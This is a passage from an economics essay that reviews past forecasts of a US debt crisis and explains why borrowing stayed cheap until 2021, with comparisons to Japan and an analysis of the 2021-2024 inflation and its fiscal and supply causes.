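In January 2012 the journal Econ Journal Watch published a symposium on how an American debt crisis might unfold. Joseph Minarik, the CED's research director, contributed *Courting an Avoidable Financial Crisis* (2012), which he made clear was a cautionary tale. It has similar triggers: an election that settles nothing, a rating agency afraid of being the last to act, or a decision by oil exporters to stop pricing oil in dollars. In this version, however, trouble in Europe could raise American interest rates either by ending or by getting worse, so it is not much use for prediction. Minarik conceded that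 a worse European crisis might help the dollar for a time.

His most useful idea was a definition of the tipping point. In an ordinary recession, interest rates fall and limit the downturn. In a debt crisis, a weaker economy makes investors doubt that the government can pay, so rates rise and deepen the recession. The reaction to the August 2011 downgrade shows that the United States had not reached that point. By then several of the supposed triggers had occurred, including political deadlock, a downgrade and debt above 60 percent of GDP.

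Arnold Kling, another contributor, tried in 2010 to estimate when a crisis might come. According to *Paper warns of U.S. debt crisis* (Barr, 2010), he compared the largest debt that investors would tolerate with the largest budget cuts that voters would accept, and admitted that both numbers were guesses. He considered dates between 2015 and 2035, and thought a crisis was "quite likely" within two decades without a change in policy, a deadline that has not yet passed.

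### Yields, deficits and debt by 2013

| Forecast or scenario | 10-year yield when made | Expected outcome | What the yield was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferguson, February 2010 | 3.7% | 5.5% during 2010 (citing Morgan Stanley) | 3.3% in December 2010 |
| Greenspan, June 2010 | 3.2% | low perhaps into 2011, with a risk of a sudden jump | 1.9% in December 2011 |
| CED, around the end of 2010 | about 3% | crisis by July 2012 | 1.5% in July 2012 |
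| Gross, March 2011 | 3.4% | perhaps 1.5 points higher after June 2011 | 1.9% in December 2011 |
| Simpson, March 2011 | 3.6% | crisis within a year | 2.0% in March 2012 |
| Bowles, March 2011 | 3.6% | crisis in about two years | 2.1% in March 2013 |

After the Federal Reserve suggested in May 2013 that it might soon buy fewer bonds, the 10-year yield rose from about 1.7 percent to 3.0 percent by the end of December. The increase was close to what Gross had expected two years earlier, but the yield was still lower than when he made his bet, and investors kept buying at every auction.

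The deficit fell to $680 billion in 2013, about 4 percent of GDP, as the economy recovered and the new tax increases and spending cuts took effect. Gross had written in 2011 that without entitlement cuts there would be trillion-dollar deficits "as far as the nose can sniff". Trillion-dollar deficits ended in 2012 and did not return until 2020, roughly when Burman had expected them to become normal.

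Debt held by the public reached about 72 percent of GDP in 2013. Conrad had told his committee that the Bowles-Simpson plan would stabilize the ratio by 2014 and then cut it to 60 percent by 2023. Without the plan, the ratio stayed between about 72 and 74 percent until 2015, then started to rise again.

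## Why borrowing stayed cheap until 2021

Debt held by the public grew from about $5 trillion in 2007 to $22 trillion in 2021, or from 35 percent of GDP to nearly 100 percent. Net interest grew much less, from $237 billion to $352 billion, and was about 1.6 percent of GDP in both years. The average interest rate on the debt had fallen from about 4.8 percent to 1.6 percent as the Treasury replaced maturing bonds with new ones at lower rates. At the 2007 rate, the government would have paid about $1 trillion in interest in 2021, roughly what Bowles had told senators to expect by 2020.

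The fall in interest rates more than offset the extra debt. In August 2007 CBO projected that net interest would average 1.6 percent of GDP from 2008 to 2017. It averaged 1.4 percent, even though the debt ratio averaged 34 percentage points higher than projected (Dynan 2023, *High and Rising US Federal Debt*). Between the early 1990s and 2023, forecasters cut their expectations for the 10-year Treasury yield by 3 to 4 percentage points, but their inflation forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 point. Most of the fall was therefore in real interest rates, and economists still disagree about what caused it.

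### More saving and less investment

The real yield on a 10-year Treasury bond fell from 4.3 percent in January 2000, when officials expected to pay off almost the whole debt, to −0.1 percent in February 2020, when debt was on course to pass 100 percent of GDP (Furman and Summers, 2020). The yield should have risen, according to the textbook argument that had frightened Krugman in 2003. Furman and Summers are Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers, both former White House economic advisers. Their paper, *A Reconsideration of Fiscal Policy in the Era of Low Interest Rates*, cites an estimate that real rates in rich countries would have fallen by about 7 percentage points if governments had not borrowed more, expanded social insurance and cut taxes on capital. Forces in the private economy must therefore have been pushing rates down strongly.

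Population ageing may be one reason interest rates stayed low. People who expect a longer retirement save more for it, and a slow-growing labor force needs fewer new offices and machines, so businesses borrow less. More saving and less borrowing both lower interest rates. Rising inequality has a similar effect, because the rich save a larger share of their income.

Summers put more emphasis on weak investment. In 2013 he revived the term "secular stagnation", which the economist Alvin Hansen had used in the 1930s, to describe an economy in which people want to save more than businesses want to invest even when interest rates are close to zero. Computers and other equipment had become much cheaper, so a given project required less borrowing. Law firms needed less office space per lawyer, and companies such as Airbnb made more use of existing buildings. As evidence, Furman and Summers note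 that in 2018 and 2019 the economy grew by only 2.6 percent a year and inflation stayed below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, even though interest rates were low and Congress had widened the deficit by as much as it usually does in a recession.

In 2015, Lukasz Rachel and Thomas Smith of the Bank of England tried to measure how much each of these causes contributed. They estimated that real interest rates worldwide had fallen by about 4.5 percentage points since the 1980s, and thought they could explain 4 of those points.

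| Cause | Effect on world real interest rates |
| --- | --- |
| Slower expected growth | −1.0 points |
| Ageing and other population changes | −0.9 |
| Wider gap between safe rates and the return on capital | −0.7 |
| Cheaper capital goods | −0.5 |
| Higher inequality | −0.45 |
| Extra saving in emerging economies | −0.25 |
| Less public investment | −0.2 |

These figures depend on guesses about how strongly saving and investment respond to interest rates, so they are best read as a ranking of causes. No single cause explains even a quarter of the fall. Ageing is also too slow to explain the sudden drops in rates in 2008 and 2020, and it was already expected. Furman and Summers show that the Social Security trustees largely anticipated in their long-term forecasts that ageing would slow growth, but entirely missed the fall in real interest rates.

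If interest rates were low because businesses had run out of good projects to invest in, the return on capital should have fallen too, and by one measure it did not. According to *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (Blanchard 2019), the earnings of American companies have been about 10 percent of the replacement cost of their capital since the late 1970s. As a share of the companies' market value, however, earnings fell from about 10 percent in the early 1980s to 5 percent. Olivier Blanchard thinks the most likely reason for the difference is monopoly profits, which raise a company's earnings and market value without making new investment more worthwhile. In that case the return on new capital probably did fall, though Blanchard admits that the ratio of market value to capital is often hard to explain.

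### Foreign buyers and the Federal Reserve

Other explanations are specific to government bonds. Investors accept a lower return on Treasury securities because they are safe, easy to sell and widely accepted as collateral. Economists call the return investors give up the convenience yield. Foreign central banks are especially willing to give up this return because the dollar is the main currency in which they keep their reserves, or emergency savings. Dollar assets make up 57 percent of global currency reserves, according to McCombs School of Business' *History Offers Warning on Dollar and Deficits*.

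Estimates of how much reserve status lowers American interest rates vary widely. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation cites an estimate of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Kenneth Rogoff suggests 0.5 to 1 point in his essay *America's Coming Crash* (2025), and *Dollar Erosion* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) estimates 0.9 points. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the fall in real yields between 2000 and 2020. The dollar was already the reserve currency in 2000, when the real yield was 4.3 percent, so its status can't explain why yields then fell so far, although it can explain why the United States pays less than it otherwise would.

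Growing foreign demand for Treasury securities does not easily explain why yields fell. Roubini and Setser thought in 2005 that this demand was lowering yields by up to 2 percentage points. But Furman and Summers note that the current account deficit roughly halved over the following decade while real rates kept falling. The foreign share of federal debt peaked at about 44 percent around 2014 and then declined, yet yields stayed low. Returns on stocks, real estate and risky bonds fell along with Treasury yields, which suggests that investors wanted assets of all kinds, not only safe ones. A growing shortage of Treasury securities should also have pushed their yields further below private rates, but the negative swap spread that had alarmed Greenspan meant that Treasury yields were above swap rates.

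Ferguson and Gross attributed low borrowing costs to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases. When the central bank buys long-term bonds, it leaves fewer for private investors, who then accept a smaller term premium, the extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Federal Reserve economists estimated in 2017 that its holdings were keeping the 10-year yield about 1 percentage point lower. That is a substantial effect, but real rates had been falling long before the first purchases in 2008. Furman and Summers add that short-term rates fell as much as long-term ones. They also argue that if the central bank had been holding rates artificially low for decades, total spending should have grown unusually fast, but it kept falling short of forecasts.

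The purchases also saved the government money in a way the budget's interest figures don't show. The Federal Reserve pays for bonds by creating bank reserves, which are in effect very short-term government debt. In 2019 it earned $103 billion in interest, paid out $41 billion, mostly on reserves, and sent $55 billion to the Treasury. The saving lasts only while short-term rates are below the yields on the bonds the Fed bought.

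Furman and Summers conclude that central banks and the demand for safe assets played only a minor part in keeping rates low, and that the exact cause hardly matters for policy unless it affects how long low rates will last. That exception matters a great deal for forecasts of a debt crisis, because foreign governments and central banks can stop buying bonds within months, while savers will not suddenly stop preparing for retirement. Francis Warnock, in *How Dangerous Is U.S. Government Debt?*, argues that a foreign sell-off came close to happening in 2009. By available estimates, purchases by foreigners and the Federal Reserve could have lowered yields by perhaps 1 to 2 percentage points. Losing those purchases would have made government borrowing more expensive, but real yields would still have been well below those of 2000.

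### Blanchard on debt when growth exceeds interest

By 2019 many economists had accepted that rates might stay low and started to ask whether large debts were as costly as they had taught. Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued that they were not in his presidential lecture to the American Economic Association that January. He showed that the interest rate on US debt had normally been below the growth rate, while most official analysis still assumed it would normally be above. From 1950 to 2018 GDP grew by 6.3 percent a year, including inflation, while the 10-year Treasury yield averaged 5.6 percent and the one-year rate 4.7 percent. After allowing for the maturity of the debt and the taxes that some bondholders pay on the interest, he put the average cost of borrowing at 3.8 percent.

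When the interest rate is below the growth rate, a government can borrow once and then roll over the debt, selling new bonds to cover the interest and principal without ever raising taxes to pay for it. At Blanchard's averages, the extra debt would shrink by about 2.4 percent a year relative to GDP, halving in 29 years. To test this, he started from the actual debt ratio in different years since 1950 and calculated how it would have changed if the government had balanced its budget, apart from interest, from then on. The ratio eventually fell in every case, although without the tax adjustment it rose for a while in the 1980s.

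Blanchard then argued that crowding out may also do less harm than economists thought. If people willingly lend to the government at a very low rate, the private investment they give up cannot be worth much more to them once they allow for its risk. But less capital also lowers wages, and the harm from that depends on the average return on capital, including the premium for risk. In a simple version of his model where the safe interest rate is 2 percentage points below the growth rate, more debt makes people better off only if the average return on capital is less than 2 points above the growth rate. Company earnings are 6 to 8 points above the growth rate as a percentage of the replacement cost of capital, but much closer to it as a percentage of market value. More debt still did some harm in most of his simulations.

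He summed up by saying that "debt might not be so bad", The Fiscal Times reported. Krugman took the lecture as support for those who had opposed austerity after the financial crisis, according to the think tank Bruegel.

Blanchard's historical test assumes a primary deficit of zero, but in 2019 the US primary deficit was nearly 3 percent of GDP. Blanchard cited forecasts of roughly 3 percent for interest and 4 percent for growth. At those rates, a primary deficit of about 0.8 percent of GDP would have held the debt ratio steady at its 2019 level of 79 percent, and a larger deficit would have raised it. If a larger debt raises interest rates, the deficit that keeps the ratio steady becomes smaller.

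Blanchard made this objection himself. He cited a projection that the debt ratio would rise by almost 60 percentage points by 2043, and calculated that this could raise the safe rate by 1.2 to 1.8 points, enough to put it above the growth rate. He was reassured partly by the bond market. Based on past swings in real yields, he estimated a 5 to 15 percent chance that the 10-year real yield would be above 2 percent in five years. It passed 2 percent in 2023. He also noted that the government could lock in a real rate of 1.1 percent for 30 years by selling inflation-indexed bonds. The Treasury kept such bonds to less than a tenth of its debt.

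He found the possibility of a self-fulfilling panic among investors the hardest argument to answer, but thought it was a poor reason for modest austerity. A country that could suffer a panic with debt at 100 percent of GDP could probably suffer one at 90 percent, and reducing debt by that much might cause a recession. He preferred a commitment to tighten the budget sharply if interest rates jumped. That seems right in theory, but investors would have to believe Congress would keep the commitment.

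### Watching interest costs instead of the debt ratio

Furman and Summers also argued that the debt ratio is a misleading measure. In 1992 the countries planning the euro agreed to limit government debt to 60 percent of GDP. At the interest rates of the time, interest on that much debt cost about 5 percent of GDP a year. In 2020 Japan's net debt was 177 percent of GDP, but its interest bill was expected to be 0.2 percent of GDP. They wrote that if 60 percent was a sensible limit in 1992, a much higher one was sensible in 2020.

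They proposed tracking real interest costs, which count only the interest that exceeds the loss of value from inflation:

**real interest cost = (interest paid − inflation × last year's debt) / GDP**

A government that owes 100 percent of GDP at 4 percent interest has a real interest cost of 4 percent of GDP a year if there is no inflation. If inflation is also 4 percent, the real cost is about zero, because the debt loses as much value in a year as the government pays in interest. Furman and Summers suggested that Congress keep the projected real cost from rising quickly, or from passing 2 percent of GDP within the next decade. That limit allows an average real interest rate of 2 percent when debt is 100 percent of GDP, but only 1.3 percent when debt is 150 percent. They would let Congress borrow freely in recessions and for investments that repay their cost, but would require it to pay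 for most other permanent commitments.

Their other measure compares the debt with the present value of all future GDP. The Social Security trustees had put that value at $3,800 trillion, and the debt was then 0.5 percent of it. Like the infinite-horizon gaps of Gokhale, Smetters and Kotlikoff, this figure depends heavily on the assumed interest rate, but it makes the debt look small instead of enormous.

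Real interest cost is the better measure, but it depends on an interest rate that can change faster than the debt. Jackson (2021) made this objection just before rates rose, in *Why the National Debt Still Matters*, written for the Concord Coalition and the Global Aging Institute. CBO was projecting a 10-year Treasury yield of 1.8 percent for 2024. The coalition's economist calculated that if the yield were 4.5 percent instead and stayed there, debt in 2031 would be 125 percent of GDP instead of 107, and interest would take 29 percent of federal revenue instead of 14. The actual yield in 2024 averaged about 4.2 percent.

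A Congress that followed the Furman and Summers guideline in 2020 would therefore have seen plenty of room to borrow, then lost much of it within four years. The guideline would at least have reflected the rise in interest rates as the Treasury refinanced its bonds, whereas a limit on the debt ratio stays the same whatever the interest rate. Such a limit would have been too strict in the 2010s, when the government could have borrowed cheaply to fight high unemployment.

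### Modern Monetary Theory

Modern Monetary Theory, or MMT, goes further. Stephanie Kelton's *The Deficit Myth* (2020) is its best-known account. According to MMT, a government that issues its own currency creates money whenever it spends, so it does not need to tax or borrow first. Taxes give people a reason to want the currency, and they restrain private spending. The limit on government spending is inflation, which appears when the government and everyone else together try to buy more than the economy can produce. Advocates say Congress should then raise taxes or cut spending. Many add that the central bank can choose the interest rate on government debt, so r stays below g if officials want it to.

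In a 2019 University of Chicago poll that Jackson cites, none of 38 prominent economists agreed that countries borrowing in their own currency could ignore deficits because they can create money. The poll was a little unfair to Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), whose advocates do worry about deficits that cause inflation. But economists who favored more public spending were just as critical of MMT. Krugman called its claims "obviously indefensible", and Summers predicted that its policies would lead to inflation, higher long-term rates and capital flight.

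As proponents of modern monetary theory (MMT) say, the United States cannot be forced to default on dollar debt, and few economists dispute this. The theory's weakness is that it relies on Congress to raise taxes promptly when prices start to rise. Auerbach and Yagan found no sign that Congress has tightened the budget since 2004 in response to a worse outlook. If Congress fails to act and the central bank still holds interest rates down, lenders lose money through inflation.

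Unlike MMT economists, Furman and Summers would tighten the budget when projected interest costs rose, even with inflation on target. Jackson thinks there is little practical difference between the two positions, since both camps recommend larger deficits now and promise restraint later, which was a fair description of their advice for 2020.

### Debt worth more than the expected surpluses

Some finance economists drew nearly the opposite conclusion from low rates, that Treasury securities might be overpriced. In *The U.S. Public Debt Valuation Puzzle*, Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a government's debt should be worth the present value of its future primary surpluses, much as a company's shares should be worth the present value of its future profits. Economists had usually calculated this value using the low interest rate on Treasury securities, but Jiang and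 his coauthors argue that surpluses are much too risky for that rate. In a recession, tax revenue falls and spending rises, so the surplus disappears just when investors most need money. Investors should therefore pay less for a claim on these surpluses, as they would for shares in a company whose profits collapse in every recession.

A small adjustment for risk can greatly change how much debt a government's surpluses can support. Suppose a government will always collect 20 percent of GDP in taxes and spend 19 percent, not counting interest. If investors discount both at 2 percentage points above the growth rate, the taxes are worth 1,000 percent of GDP and the spending 950 percent, so the surpluses can support debt of 50 percent of GDP. Adding 0.1 point to the discount rate on taxes lowers their value to about 952 percent of GDP, which reduces the supportable debt to about 2 percent.

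In a 2020 draft, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the value of the debt exceeded the value of the expected surpluses by 299 percent of GDP. That gap is about three times the debt itself, so by this estimate the expected surpluses had a negative value. In a 2023 draft of *Exorbitant Privilege Gained and Lost*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues estimated that future surpluses had backed less than a third of US debt since the Second World War. The example above helps explain why the estimates differ so much, and none of them should be taken as a precise measure of overpricing. Their shared conclusion that the debt was worth more than the expected surpluses is more convincing, because the US primary surplus averaged only 0.1 percent of GDP from 1947 to 2020.

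The gap's implications for a crisis are less clear. Investors may be making a mistake, which they could correct suddenly. They may expect future Congresses to run larger surpluses than past ones, and Bohn's results gave them some reason to expect this. Or they may value the convenience of Treasury securities more than standard estimates allow. The gap does not help predict when a crisis would occur, since by these estimates it has existed for decades.

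Chen and his coauthors prefer an explanation based on the United States' position in world finance. In the published version of their paper, they find that the Dutch Republic, and then Britain in the 18th and 19th centuries, also borrowed more than their expected surpluses justified while each was the main supplier of safe assets. Surpluses backed about three-quarters of British debt before the First World War. Both countries lost their position after their debts passed 200 percent of GDP, and lenders then gave them only as much credit as their budgets supported. With only two cases, both involving ruinous wars, it is hard to say how much of the loss of position was due to debt.

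### What losing the dollar's role would cost

Choi, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Exorbitant Privilege and the Sustainability of US Public Debt*, estimate how much extra borrowing the dollar's position allows. In their model, a government that defaults loses its convenience yield and what it earns from foreigners who hold dollar banknotes. Because default would be costly, lenders trust the government with more debt, which raises the maximum sustainable debt by about 22 percent of GDP. Without the dollar's status, the government would choose to owe up to 30 percent less, or about 70 percent of GDP instead of 100. The reduction would be closer to 10 percent if the country could expect to regain that status about ten years after a default. Nearly all of the effect comes from the convenience yield.

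*Dollar Erosion* looks instead at a complete and permanent loss of reserve status without a default. Foreigners own dollar safe assets worth about half of US GDP. In the model, they accept a return on these assets 2 percentage points a year lower than they otherwise would, which saves American borrowers, public and private, 1 percent of GDP a year. If foreigners stopped valuing the assets for their convenience, Americans would have to hold them instead, and would do so only at higher interest rates. Real rates would rise by 0.9 percentage points and the dollar would fall by 8.8 percent.

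The May 2026 draft valued the total loss at $33 trillion. By September, the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Valuing the Dollar's Reserve Currency Status* (2026) put it at about $18 trillion, using historical growth and discount rates. The estimated rise in interest rates, 0.9 points, is much steadier and more relevant here. If the interest rate on the debt is 3.5 percent and growth is just under 4, that rise would put the interest rate above the growth rate once the Treasury had refinanced its older bonds.

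Part of this loss may already have happened. Jiang and colleagues find that the convenience yield on 10-year Treasury bonds fell from about 0.9 percentage points in 2023 to 0.2 at the end of 2025. The convenience yield on one-year Treasury securities, measured against safe euro assets, turned negative in mid-2024. The foreign share of US public debt has fallen to about 30 percent. The Treasury has paid higher interest as a result but has not had trouble selling bonds.

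Penn Wharton Budget Model's *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2026) estimates the debt ratio beyond which no feasible tax rate would keep investors lending to the government. In 2023 the University of Pennsylvania group put this limit at roughly 200 percent of GDP. The 2026 update finds conditions more favorable because households' other wealth has grown faster than GDP. But the group warns that the market for federal debt would fail sooner if investors stopped believing that the government would eventually fix its budget.

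### Japan's missing crisis

Japan's government owes much more than the US government relative to GDP, and economists have also forecast when it would face a crisis. The most careful of these forecasts is *Defying Gravity* (2014), by Takeo Hoshi and Takatoshi Ito. Japanese savers, mostly through banks and insurers, owned more than 90 percent of their government's bonds and accepted yields below 1 percent. Hoshi and Ito projected that, without a large change in the budget, the debt would exceed the financial assets of the Japanese private sector within about ten years. The government would then have to borrow from foreigners, who would want much higher yields. A crisis could start earlier if savers saw this coming.

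This forecast was better than Bowles's or Simpson's because it specified which quantity would run out and why. Ten years later there had been no crisis. Gross debt was still about 240 percent of GDP, and the 10-year yield was around 1 percent.

The most obvious reason is the Bank of Japan's bond buying. The bank started buying on a huge scale in April 2013, and from 2016 to March 2024 it held the 10-year yield near a target of about zero. It still owns about 46 percent of the government's bonds, according to Wakimoto (2026, *JFR-rg*), a paper on how Japan has kept its debt stable. These purchases removed the danger that nervous savers would push yields up early. But the limit Hoshi and Ito had described remained, because the bank paid for the bonds with reserves, which are also government debt that private banks have to hold.

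The limit also rose. Household financial assets grew from about 1,600 trillion yen in 2013 to more than 2,200 trillion in 2024, partly because stock prices rose and government deficits moved money to the private sector. The government also raised its consumption tax from 5 to 8 percent in 2014 and to 10 percent in 2019. Interest was negligible, and when inflation returned in 2022, GDP in yen began to grow faster than the debt. Hirofumi Wakimoto calculates that with debt at 240 percent of GDP, a growth rate only 0.8 points above the interest rate lowers the ratio by 1.9 points a year.

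Japanese savers paid for some of this, because their deposits earned almost nothing while prices rose and the yen lost about half its value against the dollar between 2012 and 2024. A forecast of a slow loss of income and purchasing power would have been more accurate than the forecasts of a collapse.

Yields have risen since the Bank of Japan gave up its target. The 10-year yield was about 0.6 percent at the end of 2023, 1.1 percent a year later and 2.1 percent at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the 40-year yield passed 4 percent for the first time, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to suspend the consumption tax on food. The government could still sell its bonds, and real yields were still low because inflation had been above 2 percent for most of the period. In 2014, a rise of this size would have looked like the predicted crisis.

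The larger a government's debt, the faster it grows relative to GDP when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. Wakimoto (2026), in *JFR-rg Part II*, calculates that an interest rate 3.2 points above growth would add 7.7 percent of GDP to Japan's debt each year, not counting any new primary deficit. Wakimoto also assumes that domestic savers will hold a shrinking share of the debt as the population ages, so Hoshi and Ito may turn out to have been wrong mainly about the date.

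The United States cannot count on its lenders to be as patient as Japan's were. Japan as a whole lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows, and its government could rely on savers who mostly kept their money at home. America's foreign lenders have less reason to accept years of returns below inflation.

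## Inflation and higher interest rates: 2021 to 2024

US consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, the most in four decades, while the Treasury was paying about 2 percent on its debt. Krugman had predicted in 2003 that politicians would print money to pay the government's bills, and Gross had warned in 2011 of a default by stealth. The predicted crisis may therefore have arrived late, in the form of inflation.

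### What bondholders lost

Most Treasury securities pay a fixed number of dollars. Unexpected inflation therefore works like a tax on their owners, as Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Can Higher Inflation Help Offset the Effects of Larger Government Debt?* (2021) explains. In 2021, only about 7.5 percent of the debt was in bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

Suppose an investor in December 2020 owned a Treasury bond that would pay $1,000 three years later. *On the Mechanics of Fiscal Inflations* (Bassetto, Benzoni and Hall, 2024) estimates from bond yields that investors then expected inflation of about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the $1,000 would have bought what $956 bought in 2020. Inflation averaged 5.6 percent a year instead, so the $1,000 bought only what $849 bought in 2020. The investor lost $107 in 2020 dollars, or 11 percent of the expected value, although the Treasury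 paid in full and on time.

Owners of long-term bonds lost the most, as Hall and Sargent (2023) point out. A 10-year bond bought for $1,000 at the end of 2020 paid about 0.9 percent a year. Three years later new bonds paid about 3.9 percent, so the old bond was worth only about $820. That amount plus the interest received could buy what about $720 had bought in 2020. Part of this loss came from higher real interest rates rather than inflation.

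Bassetto and his coauthors estimate that unexpected inflation from 2021 to 2023 transferred between 1.3 and 4.0 percent of 2020 GDP from bondholders to the government. To be cautious, they counted only debt owned by private investors and excluded debt due within a year. They also cite an estimate that investors in 2017 saw about a 0.3 percent chance that inflation would reduce the debt by more than 4 percent of GDP.

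Inflation probably had a larger effect on the debt ratio. Debt held by the public grew from $21 trillion in September 2020 to $26.3 trillion in September 2023, but stayed just under 100 percent of GDP. Prices across the economy rose by about 16 percent over those three years. If they had risen by 2 percent a year instead, the same debt would have been about 107 percent of GDP, or 9 points higher. This estimate is rough because lower inflation would also have changed tax revenue, benefits and interest payments.

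Bondholders took this loss only once. By the end of 2023, new lenders were earning interest above the inflation rate, and the government was still running a primary deficit of nearly 4 percent of GDP.

### Whether doubts about repayment caused the inflation

Inflation can cost bondholders money without the debt having caused it. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions* (2025) that the debt did cause it. He relies on the fiscal theory of the price level, which starts from the same idea that led Jiang and colleagues to suspect that Treasury securities were overpriced:

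**government debt in dollars / price level = present value of expected primary surpluses**

In this theory, the price level adjusts until the real value of the debt equals the value of the surpluses people expect. If people doubt that future surpluses will repay the debt, they try to exchange their bonds and money for goods, which pushes prices up. Suppose a government owes $100 and borrows another $40, but people expect surpluses to repay only the original debt and $26 of the new debt. Surpluses worth $126 must then cover $140 of debt, so prices rise by 11 percent.

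The theory doesn't imply that every deficit causes inflation. After 2008 the government promised to reduce its deficits later, and Cochrane thinks people more or less believed it. In 2021 Congress suspended the rules that required it to offset new spending, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued that low interest rates made it smart to "act big". Cochrane also blames ideas that were influential at the time, including Blanchard's lecture and Modern Monetary Theory.

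In *Inflation*, Cochrane (2026) estimates how much of the new debt people did not expect the government to repay. Prices rose 23 percent between February 2020 and February 2025, about 13 points more than they would have at 2 percent a year. Over the same five years, the debt grew about 39 percent more than he assumes people had expected. Inflation therefore offset about a third of the unexpected borrowing, which suggests people expected the government to repay the other two-thirds.

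His most interesting evidence is a comparison of two rounds of money creation. After 2008 the Federal Reserve created trillions of dollars to buy existing bonds, and inflation stayed low. During the pandemic it created about $3 trillion to buy bonds while the government was sending checks to households and businesses, and inflation followed. If only the quantity of money mattered, the earlier purchases should have been just as inflationary. But the comparison doesn't show that people doubted the debt would be repaid. They may have spent the money, which would raise prices even if everyone expected higher taxes later to repay the debt.

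Cochrane also points to the timing. Inflation rose sharply early in 2021, as the new Biden administration proposed another $1.9 trillion of spending, and eased from mid-2022, when further large bills looked unlikely to pass. He writes that by then it was clear the Democrats would lose the Senate that November, but they kept it and lost the House. Oil prices also peaked in June 2022, so the timing fits other explanations equally well.

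Bond yields are a bigger problem for Cochrane's account. At the end of 2021, with inflation at 7 percent, the 10-year Treasury yield was only about 1.5 percent. Investors who had lost faith in the government would normally demand a higher yield. Cochrane could answer that they expected a one-time rise in prices rather than lasting inflation, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. He offers his account as "maybe even plausible, but certainly not as proof".

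Congress's actions since then give the doubters some support. *Fiscal Consequences of the US War on COVID* (Hall and Sargent, 2025) compares the pandemic with four earlier American wars. Spending and taxes both rose permanently as a share of GDP after those wars. Part of the extra pandemic spending also remained, but taxes had not risen relative to GDP.

Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, tested the theory on 37 countries. They reasoned that a government that relies on inflation to pay for a burst of spending needs less of it if it has a large debt to devalue, and if that debt has a long time to run:

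**extra inflation per year = share paid by inflation × extra spending / (debt ratio × average maturity in years)**

A government that spends an extra 10 percent of GDP and has debt of 100 percent of GDP with an average maturity of five years would need 2 extra percentage points of inflation a year to cover the whole cost. Countries that needed more inflation by this measure did have more, and Barro and Bianchi estimate that inflation paid for about 80 percent of the extra spending. Cochrane's figure for the United States is much lower, at a third. Barro and Bianchi's main comparison has only 21 observations, because they count the euro area as one, and it can't easily show whether inflation came from doubts about repayment or from people spending the money they received.

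*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler 2024) isolates the effect of deficits more cleanly by studying two Senate elections in Georgia in January 2021, which decided whether the Democrats could pass a large stimulus. Investment banks typically gave the Democrats a 50 percent chance of winning both, and expected $900 billion of stimulus if they did and none otherwise. Their victory therefore raised expected deficits by $450 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP. The price of insurance against inflation implied that investors now expected prices after two years to be 0.39 percent higher than they had expected before the elections.

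That implies that prices rise by 0.19 percent for each 1 percent of GDP in deficits. The stimulus laws of December 2020 and March 2021 cost 13 percent of GDP, so they would have raised prices by about 2.5 percent, a third of the inflation of 2021 and 2022. The estimate depends on a few days of trading that coincided with the storming of the Capitol, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between countries.

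### Shortages and the Federal Reserve

The main rival explanation is that shortages drove up prices. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, separated the causes using a model of how wages, prices and expected inflation affect each other. They found that most of the early inflation came from energy, food and goods in short supply, such as cars. A shortage of workers contributed little at first, though they expected its effect to last longer. Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024) reported that researchers who applied the model to other countries also found that tight labor markets had "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff".

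Cochrane objects that a shortage of televisions explains why they become more expensive relative to restaurant meals, but not why both become more expensive, since buyers need the money to pay the higher prices. The objection is fair, but employers rarely cut wages and many firms are slow to cut prices, so a large increase in some prices tends to raise the average unless the central bank forces spending down. Cochrane accepts that the shortages came first and that the government chose to accommodate them.

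The Federal Reserve could have done more to limit the inflation. It kept its short-term rate near zero until March 2022, a year after inflation began to rise. Sumner, in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, argues that the Fed failed to offset the deficits with tighter money in 2021 and would be far more likely to do so now. Hazell and Hobler's results support his first claim. They found that short-term interest rates did not respond to the Georgia elections, so real rates fell as expected inflation rose.

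These explanations overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Bernanke and Blanchard agree that strong demand, which the stimulus increased, helped cause the shortages and the rise in commodity prices. Pandemic borrowing probably caused a substantial part of the inflation, and the Federal Reserve allowed it. The evidence that the inflation also required lenders to doubt the government would repay them is much weaker. If they had no such doubts, the economy overheated and inflation reduced the real value of bondholders' investments, but this was not an early stage of the crisis that forecasters had warned about.

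### Who saw it coming

Very few people forecast the inflation. Summers (2022) recalled that in early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2 percent and saw practically no chance that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would exceed 4 percent that year. Core inflation for the year was 4.9 percent.

Summers himself had warned in February 2021 that there was a chance the proposed stimulus would set off "inflation pressures of a kind we have not seen in a generation". He argued that the spending, about $150 billion a month, was at least three times the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce, while the 2009 stimulus had filled only about half of that year's gap. His argument is quoted in Noahpinion's *Larry Summers' misplaced stimulus anxiety*, a critical response from the time.

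Blanchard gave a similar warning. He and Bernanke later concluded that the critics had been right about inflation but partly wrong about its cause, which they had expected to be an overheated labor market. Cochrane and the economist Kevin Hassett also warned of inflation in 2021, though Cochrane says their warning was much less influential than Summers's.

None of this depended on the debt ratio reaching a dangerous level. A few months earlier, Summers and Furman had argued that the government could afford to borrow more, and the two positions are consistent. Earlier debt forecasters such as Krugman had expected inflation to come from the cost of retirees' benefits rather than from a temporary stimulus.

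### Why higher rates reach the budget slowly

The Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent in the summer of 2023. The 10-year Treasury yield averaged 3.8 percent in the first nine months of 2023, according to Dynan. The average interest rate on the government's debt rose more slowly because a fixed-rate bond keeps its original rate until it matures.

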